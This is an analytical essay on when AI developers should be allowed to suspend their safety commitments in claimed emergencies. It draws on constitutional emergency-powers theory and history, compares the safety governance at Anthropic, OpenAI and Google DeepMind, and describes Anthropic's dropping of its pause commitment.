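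Standards might also fall so gradually that nobody objects. Suppose ten companies in turn each raise the total risk by 5%, and each decides that so small an increase is acceptable. The total risk would rise by 63%, though no company approved an increase of that size. Williams and colleagues think both patterns are plausible unless a regulator or some other body monitors the total. Stelling and colleagues also warn that measuring risk against competitors could lead companies to weaken their standards collectively.

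Marginal-risk arguments also raise a moral difficulty, which Williams and colleagues illustrate with an example from negligence law. A worker spends time at five asbestos mines without protection, and exposure at any two would be enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill without its mine. Some courts would hold all five operators liable anyway, because otherwise nobody would answer for an illness they caused together. Developers who all relied on marginal-risk arguments would be in a similar position. A developer that had recognised a risk, guarded against it and then removed the safeguard would also find it hard to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

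Companies have some reason to keep their safeguards because of this legal risk and because a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff. It is hard to say whether these reasons would outweigh the pressure to match a rival.

### A worked example

Let *p* be the chance that a claimed emergency is real, *B* the harm that suspending the safeguard would avert if the emergency is real, and *C* the harm that suspension would add either way. Suspension is worthwhile only if the expected harm averted, *pB*, is greater than *C*, so *p* must be greater than *C*/*B*.

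If *B* is 10 and *C* is 2, the bar is 20%. Suppose a developer faces ten claimed emergencies over several years and only one is real. If it suspends its safeguards every time, it averts 10 units of harm and adds 20, for a net loss of 10. If it always refuses, it adds no harm but fails to avert the one real disaster. If it could identify the real emergency perfectly, it would suspend its safeguards only then, for a net gain of 8.

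Real judges make mistakes, and every false alarm they accept causes a loss of 2. A judge who recognised the real emergency but also accepted four of the nine false ones would do no better than a rule of never suspending, and one who accepted five would do worse. Whether exceptions are a good idea therefore depends heavily on how well the judge can tell real emergencies from false ones.

A developer is likely to be a poor judge of an emergency if suspending a safeguard would let it save computing power, release a product months earlier or keep a customer. Suppose that an emergency is real only if a rival's model is dangerous, its safeguards are weak and a catastrophe is close. An impartial judge estimates the chances at 50%, 50% and 40%, with each estimate assuming that the earlier conditions hold. The combined chance is 10%, well below the bar. A developer that wants to go ahead interprets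 the same ambiguous evidence a little more generously and estimates 65%, 65% and 60%. None of these estimates looks outrageous alone, but the combined chance is about 25%, which is above the bar, so the developer suspends the safeguard. If the impartial estimate was right, the expected result is a net harm of 1.

A developer that wrongly suspends a safeguard may never discover its mistake, because if no catastrophe follows, it can believe that the suspension worked. It may also be unable to separate its reasons from its interests. Anthropic said that it dropped its pledge to pause partly because of "heightened competition", according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Competition can make a rival more dangerous, but it also makes safeguards more expensive for the company that keeps them, so a developer could cite competition out of concern for safety or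 out of self-interest.

Even people with nothing to gain tend to overestimate the danger in a crisis. Gross draws on psychological research to explain why governments overreact to terrorism. People think an event is more likely if they can easily picture it. They give too much weight to small chances of terrible outcomes, and strong fear can make them ignore probability altogether. They also undervalue costs that will come later, and an emergency leaves them little time to correct these errors. Gross was writing about governments and the public, but executives who believe a rival is about to cause a catastrophe would probably make similar mistakes.

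The formula is unreliable when the claimed disaster is very large. If a developer claims that *B* is 1,000 instead of 10, the required probability of catastrophe falls from 20% to 0.2%, and nobody can reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.3% chance. Almost any claim would pass if the disaster were large enough. But *C* can be just as large, because the safeguard may itself protect against a catastrophe, as in the scenario by Wasil and colleagues. A developer that uses the worst case to estimate *B* must therefore do the same for *C*.

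*C* should also include the effect on later decisions. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one original aim of these policies was to create "forcing functions". If a company may not train its next model until certain protections are ready, it has a strong reason to finish them quickly. Staff who expect an exception have less reason to hurry, so a suspension can weaken safeguards that the company has not built yet.

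### Gross's three models

Gross describes three ways a constitutional state can respond to a violent crisis such as a war, rebellion or terrorist attack. Officials can follow the ordinary rules whatever happens, write exceptions into the rules, or break the rules openly and let the public judge their actions. He wrote about states and left economic crises and natural disasters aside, so applying his work to AI companies is an inference.

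Under the **Business as Usual** model, a crisis gives the government no new powers. Gross's main example is *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), in which the US Supreme Court freed an Indiana civilian whom a military commission had convicted during the Civil War. Justice Davis wrote that the Constitution was law "equally in war and in peace".

The main objection is that this is naive or hypocritical, because officials who believe the nation is in danger will do what they think necessary and hide it. Gross gives the example of Israel's General Security Service, whose interrogators used force against terrorism suspects despite legal restrictions. An official commission reported in 1987 that a legal system that knew of such conduct but refused to acknowledge it could be accused of hypocrisy. If the public learns that the government breaks the law in every crisis, it may lose respect for the law in general.

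Supporters of the model reply that a firm rule is useful even if officials sometimes break it. An official who has to break the law will hesitate longer than one who only has to invoke an exception, and may decide the danger is not so great.

A developer that followed this model would have no escape clause, so it would keep its safeguards on even during a real attack and accept that people might suffer as a result. In the worked example, this is the better policy if the developer would otherwise treat more than four of the nine false alarms as real, but a bad one if the one real emergency is enormous. The developer might also quietly evade its rule, for example by deciding that its AI model had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic has moved away from this approach. Semafor quotes a board member who contrasted the more flexible policy of February 2026 with "tying [ourselves] to the mast",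 as Odysseus had his sailors do to him so that he could not steer toward the Sirens.

A company can set stricter rules for suspending some safeguards than others. Few emergencies would require weaker protection for model weights, and a theft of the weights cannot be undone, so a rule against ever weakening that protection would do little harm. A rule that delays the use of a defensive model is more likely to do harm in a crisis.

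**Accommodation.** Governments can also adapt the law to the crisis. Legislatures amend ordinary laws or pass special emergency ones, judges interpret existing laws more generously, and presidents claim that their office already includes the powers they need. Gross sees an advantage in this, because a government with lawful emergency powers can act early, while mild measures may still be enough. A government without them may hesitate until only drastic measures will work.

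His main objection is that flexible rules are easy to manipulate. A power that already exists is tempting to use, and officials may apply it to situations less and less like the emergency the legislature created it for. A US Senate committee found in the 1970s that at least 470 significant emergency-power laws were in force without time limits.

Developers' existing escape clauses fit the accommodation model. So does interpreting a threshold generously during a crisis, much as judges reinterpret a law. To use accommodation well, a developer would have to define the emergency in advance, narrowly enough to exclude a competitor's ordinary progress, and explain how suspending the particular safeguard would reduce the harm. Of the published clauses, Anthropic's from 2023 came closest to meeting these conditions.

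**Extra-Legal Measures.** Gross himself proposes this model, which keeps the rule absolute on paper but recognises that an official may sometimes have to break it. The official must then say openly what they did and why, and the public decides afterwards, through elections, courts or the legislature, whether to approve or punish it. Gross expects uncertainty about the public's decision to discourage officials from breaking the rule except in the most serious cases.

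One of his examples is Captain George Little of the US Navy. During hostilities with France, Congress allowed the navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports. President Adams ordered his captains to seize ships sailing from French ports as well, and Little captured the *Flying Fish*, a Danish ship that had left one. In 1804 the Supreme Court held that the president could not authorise seizures that Congress had not, and that Little had to pay damages himself. Congress later repaid him, so the law stayed as it was and Little did not bear the cost of an act he had thought was for the good of the country.

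A serious weakness of the model is that it depends on officials who confess and a public willing to punish them. Gross acknowledges the objection that an official ready to break one rule may also break the rule requiring disclosure. Even Thomas Jefferson, who believed he had exceeded the Constitution by buying Louisiana from France in 1803, admitted it in a private letter. Approval can also become automatic. Gross describes how people rally behind their leaders in a crisis, and notes that by the time Congress met in July 1861, Lincoln had left it little choice but to approve his actions. Gross replies that people can judge more calmly once the danger has passed, and that officials cannot be sure of approval in advance. Critics also fear that a government that breaks the law, even openly, teaches everyone else to do the same.

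A developer that followed this model would make a promise that has no exceptions. If it broke the promise, it would announce the breach, publish its evidence and accept a penalty unless somebody with authority excused it. METR's 2023 clause would have required a similar admission, but no judgement afterwards.

The penalty could correct some of the bias in the worked example. A developer that expects to gain from suspending a safeguard has less reason to suspend it if it also expects to lose that gain if the emergency turns out to be false. A developer facing a real emergency could still suspend the safeguard and expect forgiveness. The penalty would have to be large compared with the profit to work. California's fines are probably too small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, though damages in court could be much larger.

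It is also unclear who would act as the public. A company has no voters, its shareholders may have profited from the suspension, and the people it endangered may live in other countries. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it published its reasons, as Gross would want, but it changed the rule instead of admitting it had broken one. No outside body had to approve or reject the decision. Critics such as Zvi could say they trusted the company less, but they could not penalize it.

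Gross expressly leaves the question of which emergencies would justify breaking a rule for later work. A developer's strongest case for suspending a safeguard would be an attack that its model could help to stop, where the evidence is good, the suspension is narrow and no safer measure would work. A rival's weaker safeguards would seldom justify suspension, because the developer would have to make several uncertain judgements about another company and would profit from errors that favoured suspension.

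## Who should decide that an emergency exists?

A developer that would gain from suspending a safeguard is a poor judge of whether an emergency justifies it. Governments have the same problem with emergency powers. One remedy is to let someone else decide, which the Roman Republic tried more than two thousand years ago.

### The Roman dictatorship

*The law of the exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) treats the Roman dictatorship as a model for emergency powers. When an invasion or uprising threatened the city, the Senate could ask the consuls, the two elected heads of government, to appoint a dictator. The dictator could command the army and set aside ordinary legal protections, but had to step down within six months and could not use the office to remake the constitution.

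The Roman senators who called for a dictator did not gain his powers, and the consul who appointed him had to take orders from him. They therefore had little reason to declare a false emergency. This safeguard was imperfect, since a consul could appoint a friend.

Historians disagree about how far law controlled the Roman dictatorship. New Rambler Review's *The Safety of the People Is the Supreme Law* presents Benjamin Straumann's view that the office was part of the Roman legal order and subject to it. Van den Berge's *Roman Dictatorship* challenges the common view of the dictator's powers. The arrangement eventually broke down. Rome stopped appointing dictators after 202 BC, and Sulla and Caesar, the generals who revived the title in the first century BC, had armies behind them. Sulla held it without the six-month limit, and Caesar became dictator for life.

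Some modern constitutions let the same person decide that an emergency exists and use the powers that follow. Under Article 16 of the French constitution, the president must consult several officials but decides alone whether a crisis justifies exceptional powers, and then exercises them. Charles de Gaulle invoked the article in April 1961, when generals in Algiers revolted. The revolt collapsed within days, but de Gaulle kept the powers until the end of September.

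### Schmitt's objection

Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who later joined the Nazi Party, thought no rule could govern the decision that an emergency exists. His *Political Theology* (1922) opens with the claim that "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He argued that legislators write laws for normal conditions and cannot list in advance every danger to the state or every measure it might need. At most, a constitution can name the person who may act. That person must still judge whether the present situation is an emergency, and in his view, whoever makes the final decision on this holds the highest power in the state.

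Schmitt was right that somebody always has to judge. Anthropic's rule on marginal-risk arguments, for example, leaves somebody to decide when an argument plays "a major role". A longer definition would help, but people could still argue about its wording.

A rule can govern much of the decision by specifying who makes it, whose agreement they need, which kinds of events count and which powers follow. Bjørnskov and Voigt's *State of Emergency* reports that nine out of ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, and that half of the governments with such provisions used them during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to International IDEA's *Emergency Powers in Constitutions*, these provisions may let a government suspend certain rights, but usually not all.

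Germany's constitution, for example, has detailed rules for determining that the country is under armed attack or about to be. Normally the lower house of parliament decides, by a two-thirds vote and with the upper house's consent. If the situation demands immediate action and the lower house cannot meet in time, a joint committee of the two houses can decide instead, also by a two-thirds vote. If an armed attack has begun and none of these bodies can act at once, the determination counts as made when the attack began. None of these rules lets the chancellor decide alone.

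Schmitt might reply that a ruler with an army can ignore all this. That is true, but soldiers and officials also have to decide whether to obey, and they may be less willing to follow a plainly illegal order.

Emergencies can still arise when the rules leave them out. Arribas (2025), in *Regulating European emergency powers*, argues that the European Union's lack of a comprehensive emergency framework has encouraged "creative institutional practices", which carry their own dangers. He would regulate emergencies in the EU's constitutional rules instead of in ordinary legislation. A developer without an escape clause might improvise similarly, for instance by reinterpreting a threshold.

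### How to score an emergency constitution

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt developed an index for comparing these rules in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2018). It has six items:

- who may declare an emergency
- who must consent
- which events justify a declaration
- whether the executive may then dissolve parliament
- whether it may suspend human rights
- whether it may seize private property and censor the press.

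Each item scores between 0 and 1, and a constitution's overall score is the average. Higher scores mean a government can declare an emergency more easily or gains more power from it. Bjørnskov and Voigt call the first three items the costs of an emergency to the government and the other three its benefits.

Suppose a president can declare an emergency for any reason, without anyone's consent. The president may then suspend rights, seize property and censor the press, but may not dissolve parliament. This constitution scores 1 on five items and 0 on one, for an average of 0.83. If reformers required parliament's consent and limited the grounds to armed attack, and both items fell to 0, the average would be 0.5. The president would gain the same powers from an emergency but would find it much harder to declare one.

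Anthropic's 2023 escape clause set narrow grounds for suspending its safety commitments but did not require consent from anyone outside the company. Its current marginal-risk rule sets much looser grounds but requires the consent of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in some cases. A strict clause would combine narrow grounds with a requirement for outside consent.

### When governments declare emergencies

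Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why do governments call a state of emergency*, found that at least 137 countries were under a state of emergency at some point between 1985 and 2014. Countries without emergency provisions in their constitutions declared emergencies significantly more often than those with them. This is only weak evidence that written rules reduce emergency declarations, because the comparison is descriptive and the few countries without such provisions may be unusual in other ways.

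They found that where declaring an emergency was easier, governments declared more emergencies over natural disasters, but not over political turmoil. One possible explanation is that a government fighting for its survival will go through almost any procedure. A developer's claim that a reckless rival has created an emergency is more like a claim of political turmoil than of an earthquake, because it depends on contested judgements and the developer has a lot at stake. If the pattern carries over to companies, which nobody has tested, extra procedure would prevent the fewest declarations in the cases where outsiders have most reason to be suspicious.

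*When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020) studied 79 countries with Western-style constitutions. It found that more terrorist incidents made an emergency more likely, but that governments were less likely to declare one in an election year, presumably because they expected voters to dislike it. Repression generally rose substantially after a declaration. Countries already under an emergency were also more likely to suffer further attacks, which casts doubt on whether emergencies work, although governments may also keep them in force where they expect more terrorism. The executives of an AI company do not face elections, so they lack this reason to hesitate before declaring an emergency.

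Governments do not always follow the rules for declaring an emergency. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations and identified 115, about one in seven, as unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Surprisingly, declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional in countries that required a second chamber of parliament to approve them. The extra requirement may simply give governments one more rule to break, or they may skip a vote they expect to lose. Either way, a developer that adds an approval step also has to make it hard to avoid.

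It is less clear whether emergency powers help people in a crisis. Researchers applied the index to natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, adjusting for the number of people each disaster affected. More people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers, and the power to suspend rights accounted for most of the difference. The ease of declaring an emergency had no clear effect on deaths overall, but earthquakes and floods killed more people where an emergency was easy to declare.

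These are correlations, and the pattern was much the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency, so the use of the powers may not have caused the deaths. Countries that write generous emergency powers into their constitutions may also handle disasters badly for other reasons. But the data don't support the common assumption that a leader with more freedom to act will save more lives.

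Findings on repression also conflict. Davenport (1996) found that governments with emergency provisions in their constitutions were less willing to use repression. Keith and Poe (2004) found more human rights abuses where those provisions constrained the executive more tightly. Overall, the statistical evidence suggests that the wording of emergency rules matters, but it does not identify a wording that reliably works.

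### India, 1975

On June 12, 1975, a court in Allahabad found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of electoral malpractice. It cancelled her election to parliament and barred her from elected office for six years. On June 24, the Supreme Court let her remain prime minister during her appeal, but without a vote in parliament. The next night, President Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed signed a proclamation of emergency on her advice. The stated ground was that "internal disturbance" threatened India's security. The cabinet learned of it the following morning, after police had begun arresting opposition leaders.

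Over the next 21 months, the government detained more than 100,000 people without trial and censored the press. Parliament amended the constitution to protect the prime minister's election from the courts. The emergency ended in March 1977, when Gandhi lost a general election.

In India, the president formally declared the emergency and the government used the emergency powers. But the president acted on the advice of the prime minister, who in practice made both decisions. A developer's board would provide just as little separation if it always accepted the chief executive's account of a crisis.

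In 1978, India's new parliament passed the 44th Amendment. It replaced "internal disturbance" with "armed rebellion" as a ground for an emergency, so a government could no longer declare one because of strikes and protests alone. The president may now proclaim an emergency only after receiving the cabinet's decision in writing. Each house must approve the proclamation within a month, by a majority of all its members and two-thirds of those voting.

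Requiring the cabinet's written advice would have prevented Gandhi from acting before her cabinet knew, and it makes ministers share the responsibility. It would not stop a prime minister whose ministers do as they are told. Requiring a larger majority might not have stopped Gandhi in the lower house, where her party had won about two-thirds of the seats in 1971. Narrowing the ground for an emergency from a disturbance to an armed rebellion was probably the most useful change, because a rebellion is harder to invent. India has not declared a national emergency since, though it is impossible to know how much the amendment contributed to this.

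An AI developer could quite easily adopt a similarly narrow ground. "Intense competition" resembles "internal disturbance", since a company can nearly always find some. "An attack in progress that this model can help stop" is more like "armed rebellion", because outsiders can check whether hospitals or power companies are under attack.

### South Korea, 2024

At about 10:30 pm on December 3, 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in a televised address. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the government and cited a threat from "anti-state forces". South Korea's constitution allows martial law only in war, armed conflict or a similar national emergency. It also requires the cabinet to deliberate first, and Yoon had met with his ministers for about five minutes.

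The military command then issued a decree banning all political activity, including the Assembly's. The constitution does not permit a ban on the Assembly's activity, because it requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members request that. Soldiers entered the building while legislators climbed over fences to get in. At about 1 am, the 190 members present, out of 300, all voted to end martial law, including 18 from Yoon's own party. Yoon lifted the order at about 4:30 am, six hours after declaring it, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

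Yoon had to consult his cabinet, but he went ahead even though several ministers objected. The Assembly stopped him by using its power to end the emergency. He did not control the Assembly, and the constitution gave him no right to refuse. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has a role like the cabinet's when the board changes the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), because the board must consult it but can overrule its objections. Its role is closer to the Assembly's when a decision rests largely on marginal risk.

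The rule worked partly because of the circumstances. Yoon announced martial law on television, so everyone knew there was something to vote on, and thousands of people came to the Assembly to protest. Many soldiers seemed reluctant to use force. If soldiers had kept 40 more members out of the chamber, there would have been no majority. A developer's emergency would probably be much less public, since a company can switch off a filter without telling anyone outside the team that runs it.

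### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's staff experts draft each Risk Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer usually decide on it before the board and the LTBT receive it.

According to Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer also approves development and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, and receives reports that the company has broken it. One person may therefore approve an exception, interpret the rule that permits it, and hear an employee's complaint about it. Anthropic partly guards against this by letting staff take complaints to more than one person, including an executive who does not work under the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer's own conduct, one of the recipients must be a board member.

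In October 2024, Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, one of its co-founders, its Responsible Scaling Officer. A founder may care a great deal about safety and have the authority to insist on it. But founders also own shares, which may be worth more if the company releases a model sooner.

The LTBT is the closest equivalent to the Roman Senate at any of the three companies, because Anthropic designed it so that its trustees would have no financial stake in the business and would not get richer by approving a false emergency. Unlike the Senate, it does not start the process. It responds to a case that the chief executive and the officer have already approved, and it depends largely on them for information. The protection its consent provides also depends on the legal arrangements behind the trust.

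### Who decides at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. Members of the advisory group who oppose lowering a safeguard may therefore work for the leaders who want to lower it.

The committee has become more independent of management. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that in September 2024 OpenAI announced that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was no longer a member. Until then, Altman had helped oversee decisions he was responsible for as an executive. The new chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The article also notes that OpenAI's framework does not identify the members of the Safety Advisory Group, so outsiders cannot easily tell how independent they are.

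OpenAI has a separate procedure for changing its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it uses to comply with the law. Updates can come from the Safety Advisory Group, from any of five senior officials, including the heads of safety systems and preparedness, or from the company's executive leadership. The legal department oversees the process. Important changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", but the text does not explicitly require either to consent. OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days of the update, so a new rule could be in force for nearly a month before the public could read it.

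Some of these roles may have changed. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. It is unclear whether the head of preparedness still has the right to propose updates. Spreading the work might bring safety closer to the teams that build the models, but might also leave fewer people whose main job is to object.

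Leaders with this much discretion can also use it to be more careful. In the same month, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards. Because nobody needs to worry when management approves its own restriction, a company could let executives tighten safeguards alone and require somebody else's consent only to loosen them.

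### Who decides at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, lets the company consider other companies' models when judging whether a risk is acceptable. For models that people could misuse, Google DeepMind may consider how capable other public models are and how well their developers protect them. According to the framework, if similar models have few safeguards, releasing another "likely" adds little risk. The framework does not list this comparison among the considerations for deployment safeguards against misaligned models, which fits the view that a rival's recklessness is a poor reason to risk losing control of one's own model. It does allow comparisons when the company decides how well to secure the weights of either kind of model.

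It therefore matters who makes the judgment. The framework lets "the appropriate governance function" accept the risk of a small release, such as one to a few trusted testers, without the usual assessment of dangerous capabilities. For a general release of a model with critical capabilities, ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* says a corporate governance body must approve a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level.

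Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) is more specific, stating that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. An AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and board members of its parent company, Alphabet, complements this work. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the framework's new governance section "thin" and objects that the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

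The table compares the three companies. The last row describes financial interests and does not imply that anyone has acted on them.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the case | Staff experts | Safety Advisory Group | Company experts, with outsiders as needed |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | Launch Review forum, for model releases |
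| Who oversees | Board and LTBT | Board's Safety and Security Committee | AGI Futures Council complements the launch forums |
| Consent from people without a financial stake | LTBT, if marginal risk plays a major role | None specified | None specified |
| Who gains from a lower safeguard | The company and its shareholders, including founders and staff | The company and its shareholders, including the OpenAI Foundation | Alphabet and its shareholders |

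At all three companies, the people who ordinarily judge whether a safeguard may be lowered belong to the organisation it constrains. OpenAI's oversight committee also has an interest in the decision, because it belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owned about 26% of the business after a restructuring in October 2025. The foundation's directors may put its mission first, but its wealth depends heavily on the company's success. Of these arrangements, only Anthropic's rule on marginal risk clearly requires consent from people without such an interest.

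### Dividing the decision in a company

The usual objection to giving outsiders a vote is that they are slow and know too little. South Korea's legislators needed only two and a half hours to vote down martial law, despite soldiers in the building, so a handful of trustees could presumably hold a call within an hour. Their lack of knowledge is a more serious problem. Trustees cannot judge a rival's model or a cyberattack without technical help, and most of the experts they could reach quickly would be the company's own employees. A developer could reduce this problem by appointing a few independent advisers and giving them access to its test results before any crisis begins.

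The Korean arrangement, in which the executive acts first and another body can reverse the decision, suits some safeguards better than others. If a developer gave hospitals early access to a model, trustees could end that access the next morning, possibly before much harm occurred. If the developer weakened the security around its model weights and someone stole them, a later vote could not undo the theft. Trustees should therefore have to consent in advance to any suspension that could do irreversible harm.

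A developer could also borrow the Roman idea that whoever declares an emergency should give up power. Suppose a company says that only its unfinished model can stop an attack on hospitals. It could hand control of the model to an independent defence team during the emergency and agree not to sell access to it. The company would then gain nothing by using the attack as an excuse for an early release, but would give up little if it mainly wanted to stop the attack.

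In some claimed emergencies, a developer cannot give up the benefit it would get from suspending its safeguards. If it wants to drop them to stay ahead of a reckless rival, for example, its plan depends on continuing to train and use its own model, which is also how it benefits. The main protection left in that case is the consent of someone with nothing to gain from the suspension.

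## Can a safety commitment be put beyond the reach of those who made it?

Requiring consent from someone with nothing to gain protects a safeguard only as long as the developer can't remove the requirement. Anthropic's board, for example, could delete the Long-Term Benefit Trust's right of approval from the Responsible Scaling Policy after only consulting the Trust. Constitutional lawyers deal with this problem through entrenchment, which makes a rule harder to change than ordinary rules, or impossible to change.

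### Degrees of entrenchment

A notice period is the mildest form of protection. A state can leave the European Convention on Human Rights, but its obligations continue for six months after it gives notice. Greece's military government gave notice in December 1969, when it faced suspension from the Council of Europe over its abuses, and left the following June. The delay did not keep Greece in, but a notice period makes leaving nearly useless as a response to a short crisis and gives opponents time to organise.

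A supermajority rule goes further, because it gives a minority a veto. Article 79 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, requires an amendment to win two-thirds of the members of the lower house and two-thirds of the votes in the upper house, where the state governments sit. Requiring a second body's consent can be a better protection than requiring a larger majority in the first, provided that the two bodies want different things.

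A supermajority requirement fails when one side has the votes or can frighten the rest. In March 1933 the German parliament voted 444 to 94 to let Hitler's cabinet make laws that departed from the constitution. That was well over the required two-thirds, but the government had already arrested or driven out the Communist members, and stormtroopers stood in the building.

In 1949, the drafters of the Basic Law therefore put a few principles beyond the reach of any majority. Article 79(3) forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' basic role in lawmaking, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. Parliament can change everything else, and has amended the Basic Law more than sixty times.

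Somebody still has to decide what such a clause covers. In 1968 parliament amended the Basic Law so that the intelligence services could tap telephones without telling the people concerned. A body appointed by parliament would review the taps in place of the courts. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the amendment in 1970, but three of its eight judges thought that it violated Article 79(3), which lists the things that parliament may not change. The list does not include Article 79(3) itself, so German lawyers have to infer whether parliament could get round it by repealing it first, and most think that it could not.

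The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, entrenches some rights specifically against emergencies. Article 4 allows a state to derogate from most of the treaty when it officially proclaims an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. It allows no derogation from these rules:

- the right to life
- the bans on torture, slavery and servitude
- the ban on imprisoning people merely because they cannot fulfil a contract
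- the ban on punishing people for acts that were not crimes at the time
- the right to recognition as a person before the law
- freedom of thought, conscience and religion.

The list leaves out some important rights, such as free speech and most of the right to a fair trial, but includes the apparently minor one about contracts. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, explained in 2001 that some rights are on the list because suspending them would never help a government control an emergency. Jailing debtors, for example, would not help it stop an invasion. A developer could use the same test to choose which of its own rules to entrench, since it would lose little by keeping a rule that no real emergency would give it reason to break.

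The treaty has no withdrawal clause. When North Korea tried to leave in 1997, the UN Secretary-General replied that it would need the agreement of all the other parties, so it is still a party. This is about as firmly as international law can bind a state, but in 2014 a UN commission of inquiry found that North Korea systematically tortured prisoners.

### Why anyone powerful obeys a paper rule

People on both sides of the argument about the RSP invoke Odysseus tied to the mast. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster made him the standard example of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Self-binding means acting now to make a bad choice harder later, when one expects to be tempted by it. Elster insisted that this requires setting something in motion in the outside world, such as ropes and a crew ordered to ignore one's pleas, so a private resolution to ignore the Sirens would not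 count. He suggested that societies might use constitutions to bind themselves similarly.

In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster retracted much of this idea as it applies to politics. He now thought that people who write constitutions are usually trying to bind others, such as their opponents or the next generation. They often write during a crisis and may be no calmer than the people they hope to restrain. Odysseus's sailors could keep him tied up because the wax in their ears protected them from the temptation, but nobody stands outside a whole society to enforce its commitments.

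A company is better placed than a society to put a commitment beyond its own reach, because courts, regulators and stockholders could hold it to a promise. In 2023, Anthropic left the power to change the RSP with its own board rather than giving any of these groups control over it.

In a 2011 article, *Parchment and Politics*, the law professor Daryl Levinson asked why anyone with the power to ignore a paper rule would obey it. The question applies even to rules with outside enforcers, because a court has no army and also depends on powerful people obeying it. Levinson's explanations have little to do with a rule's text. People go along with an arrangement because they need some settled way of doing things, or because they expect that if they break the rules, their opponents will too. Over time they also build careers, businesses and plans around an institution, and then defend it because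 they would lose by its collapse.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and Altman was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The rule that gave them their power never changed, but almost nobody whose cooperation they needed had a stake in upholding it. Many employees were about to sell shares whose value depended on the company's survival.

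### How Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

In the first version of its RSP, in 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models' abilities.

Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, recalls that staff could follow early discussion of a new kind of policy from about January 2025. Near-final drafts circulated widely within the company for at least three months before publication. The board approved the new version only shortly before Anthropic announced it on February 24, 2026.

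Staff therefore had long notice of the change, but outsiders had none, except for some whom Karnofsky consulted privately. Version 2.2, which Anthropic published in May 2025, still described the policy as a public commitment. By then, the man leading the policy's revision had been arguing against promises of that kind for about three months. He had not yet won the argument, so version 2.2 may well have been accurate at the time, but readers had no way of knowing that the central promise was under review.

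Anthropic said three circumstances together led to the decision: its ambiguous test results gave it a weak case for asking others to act, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the safeguards for the policy's higher levels looked very hard for one company to achieve. For example, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND that called the security needed to protect model weights from the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but thought this would betray the policy's purpose.

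Karnofsky describes the problem from inside Anthropic in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the higher levels within two years. He saw no way to have the matching protections ready without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down so much that it amounted to a pause. The staff could gamble on unlikely breakthroughs or make modest improvements and hope the deadline would not arrive. He also thought the policy was distorting the company's judgement of its own models, because everyone knew how much would follow from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold.

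In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals, and publicly grades itself on them. One goal is to automate attacks on its own systems and find more flaws than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme do. Anthropic calls the goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared", so the only consequence of missing one is some embarrassment.

### Can a promise lock in the wrong action?

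Karnofsky's general argument, which applies to any company, is that a rigid commitment is "a double-edged sword". It makes the wrong action harder later on if its drafters foresee the future well enough, but makes the right action harder if they don't. The less confident they are in their foresight, the more they should hesitate to bind anyone.

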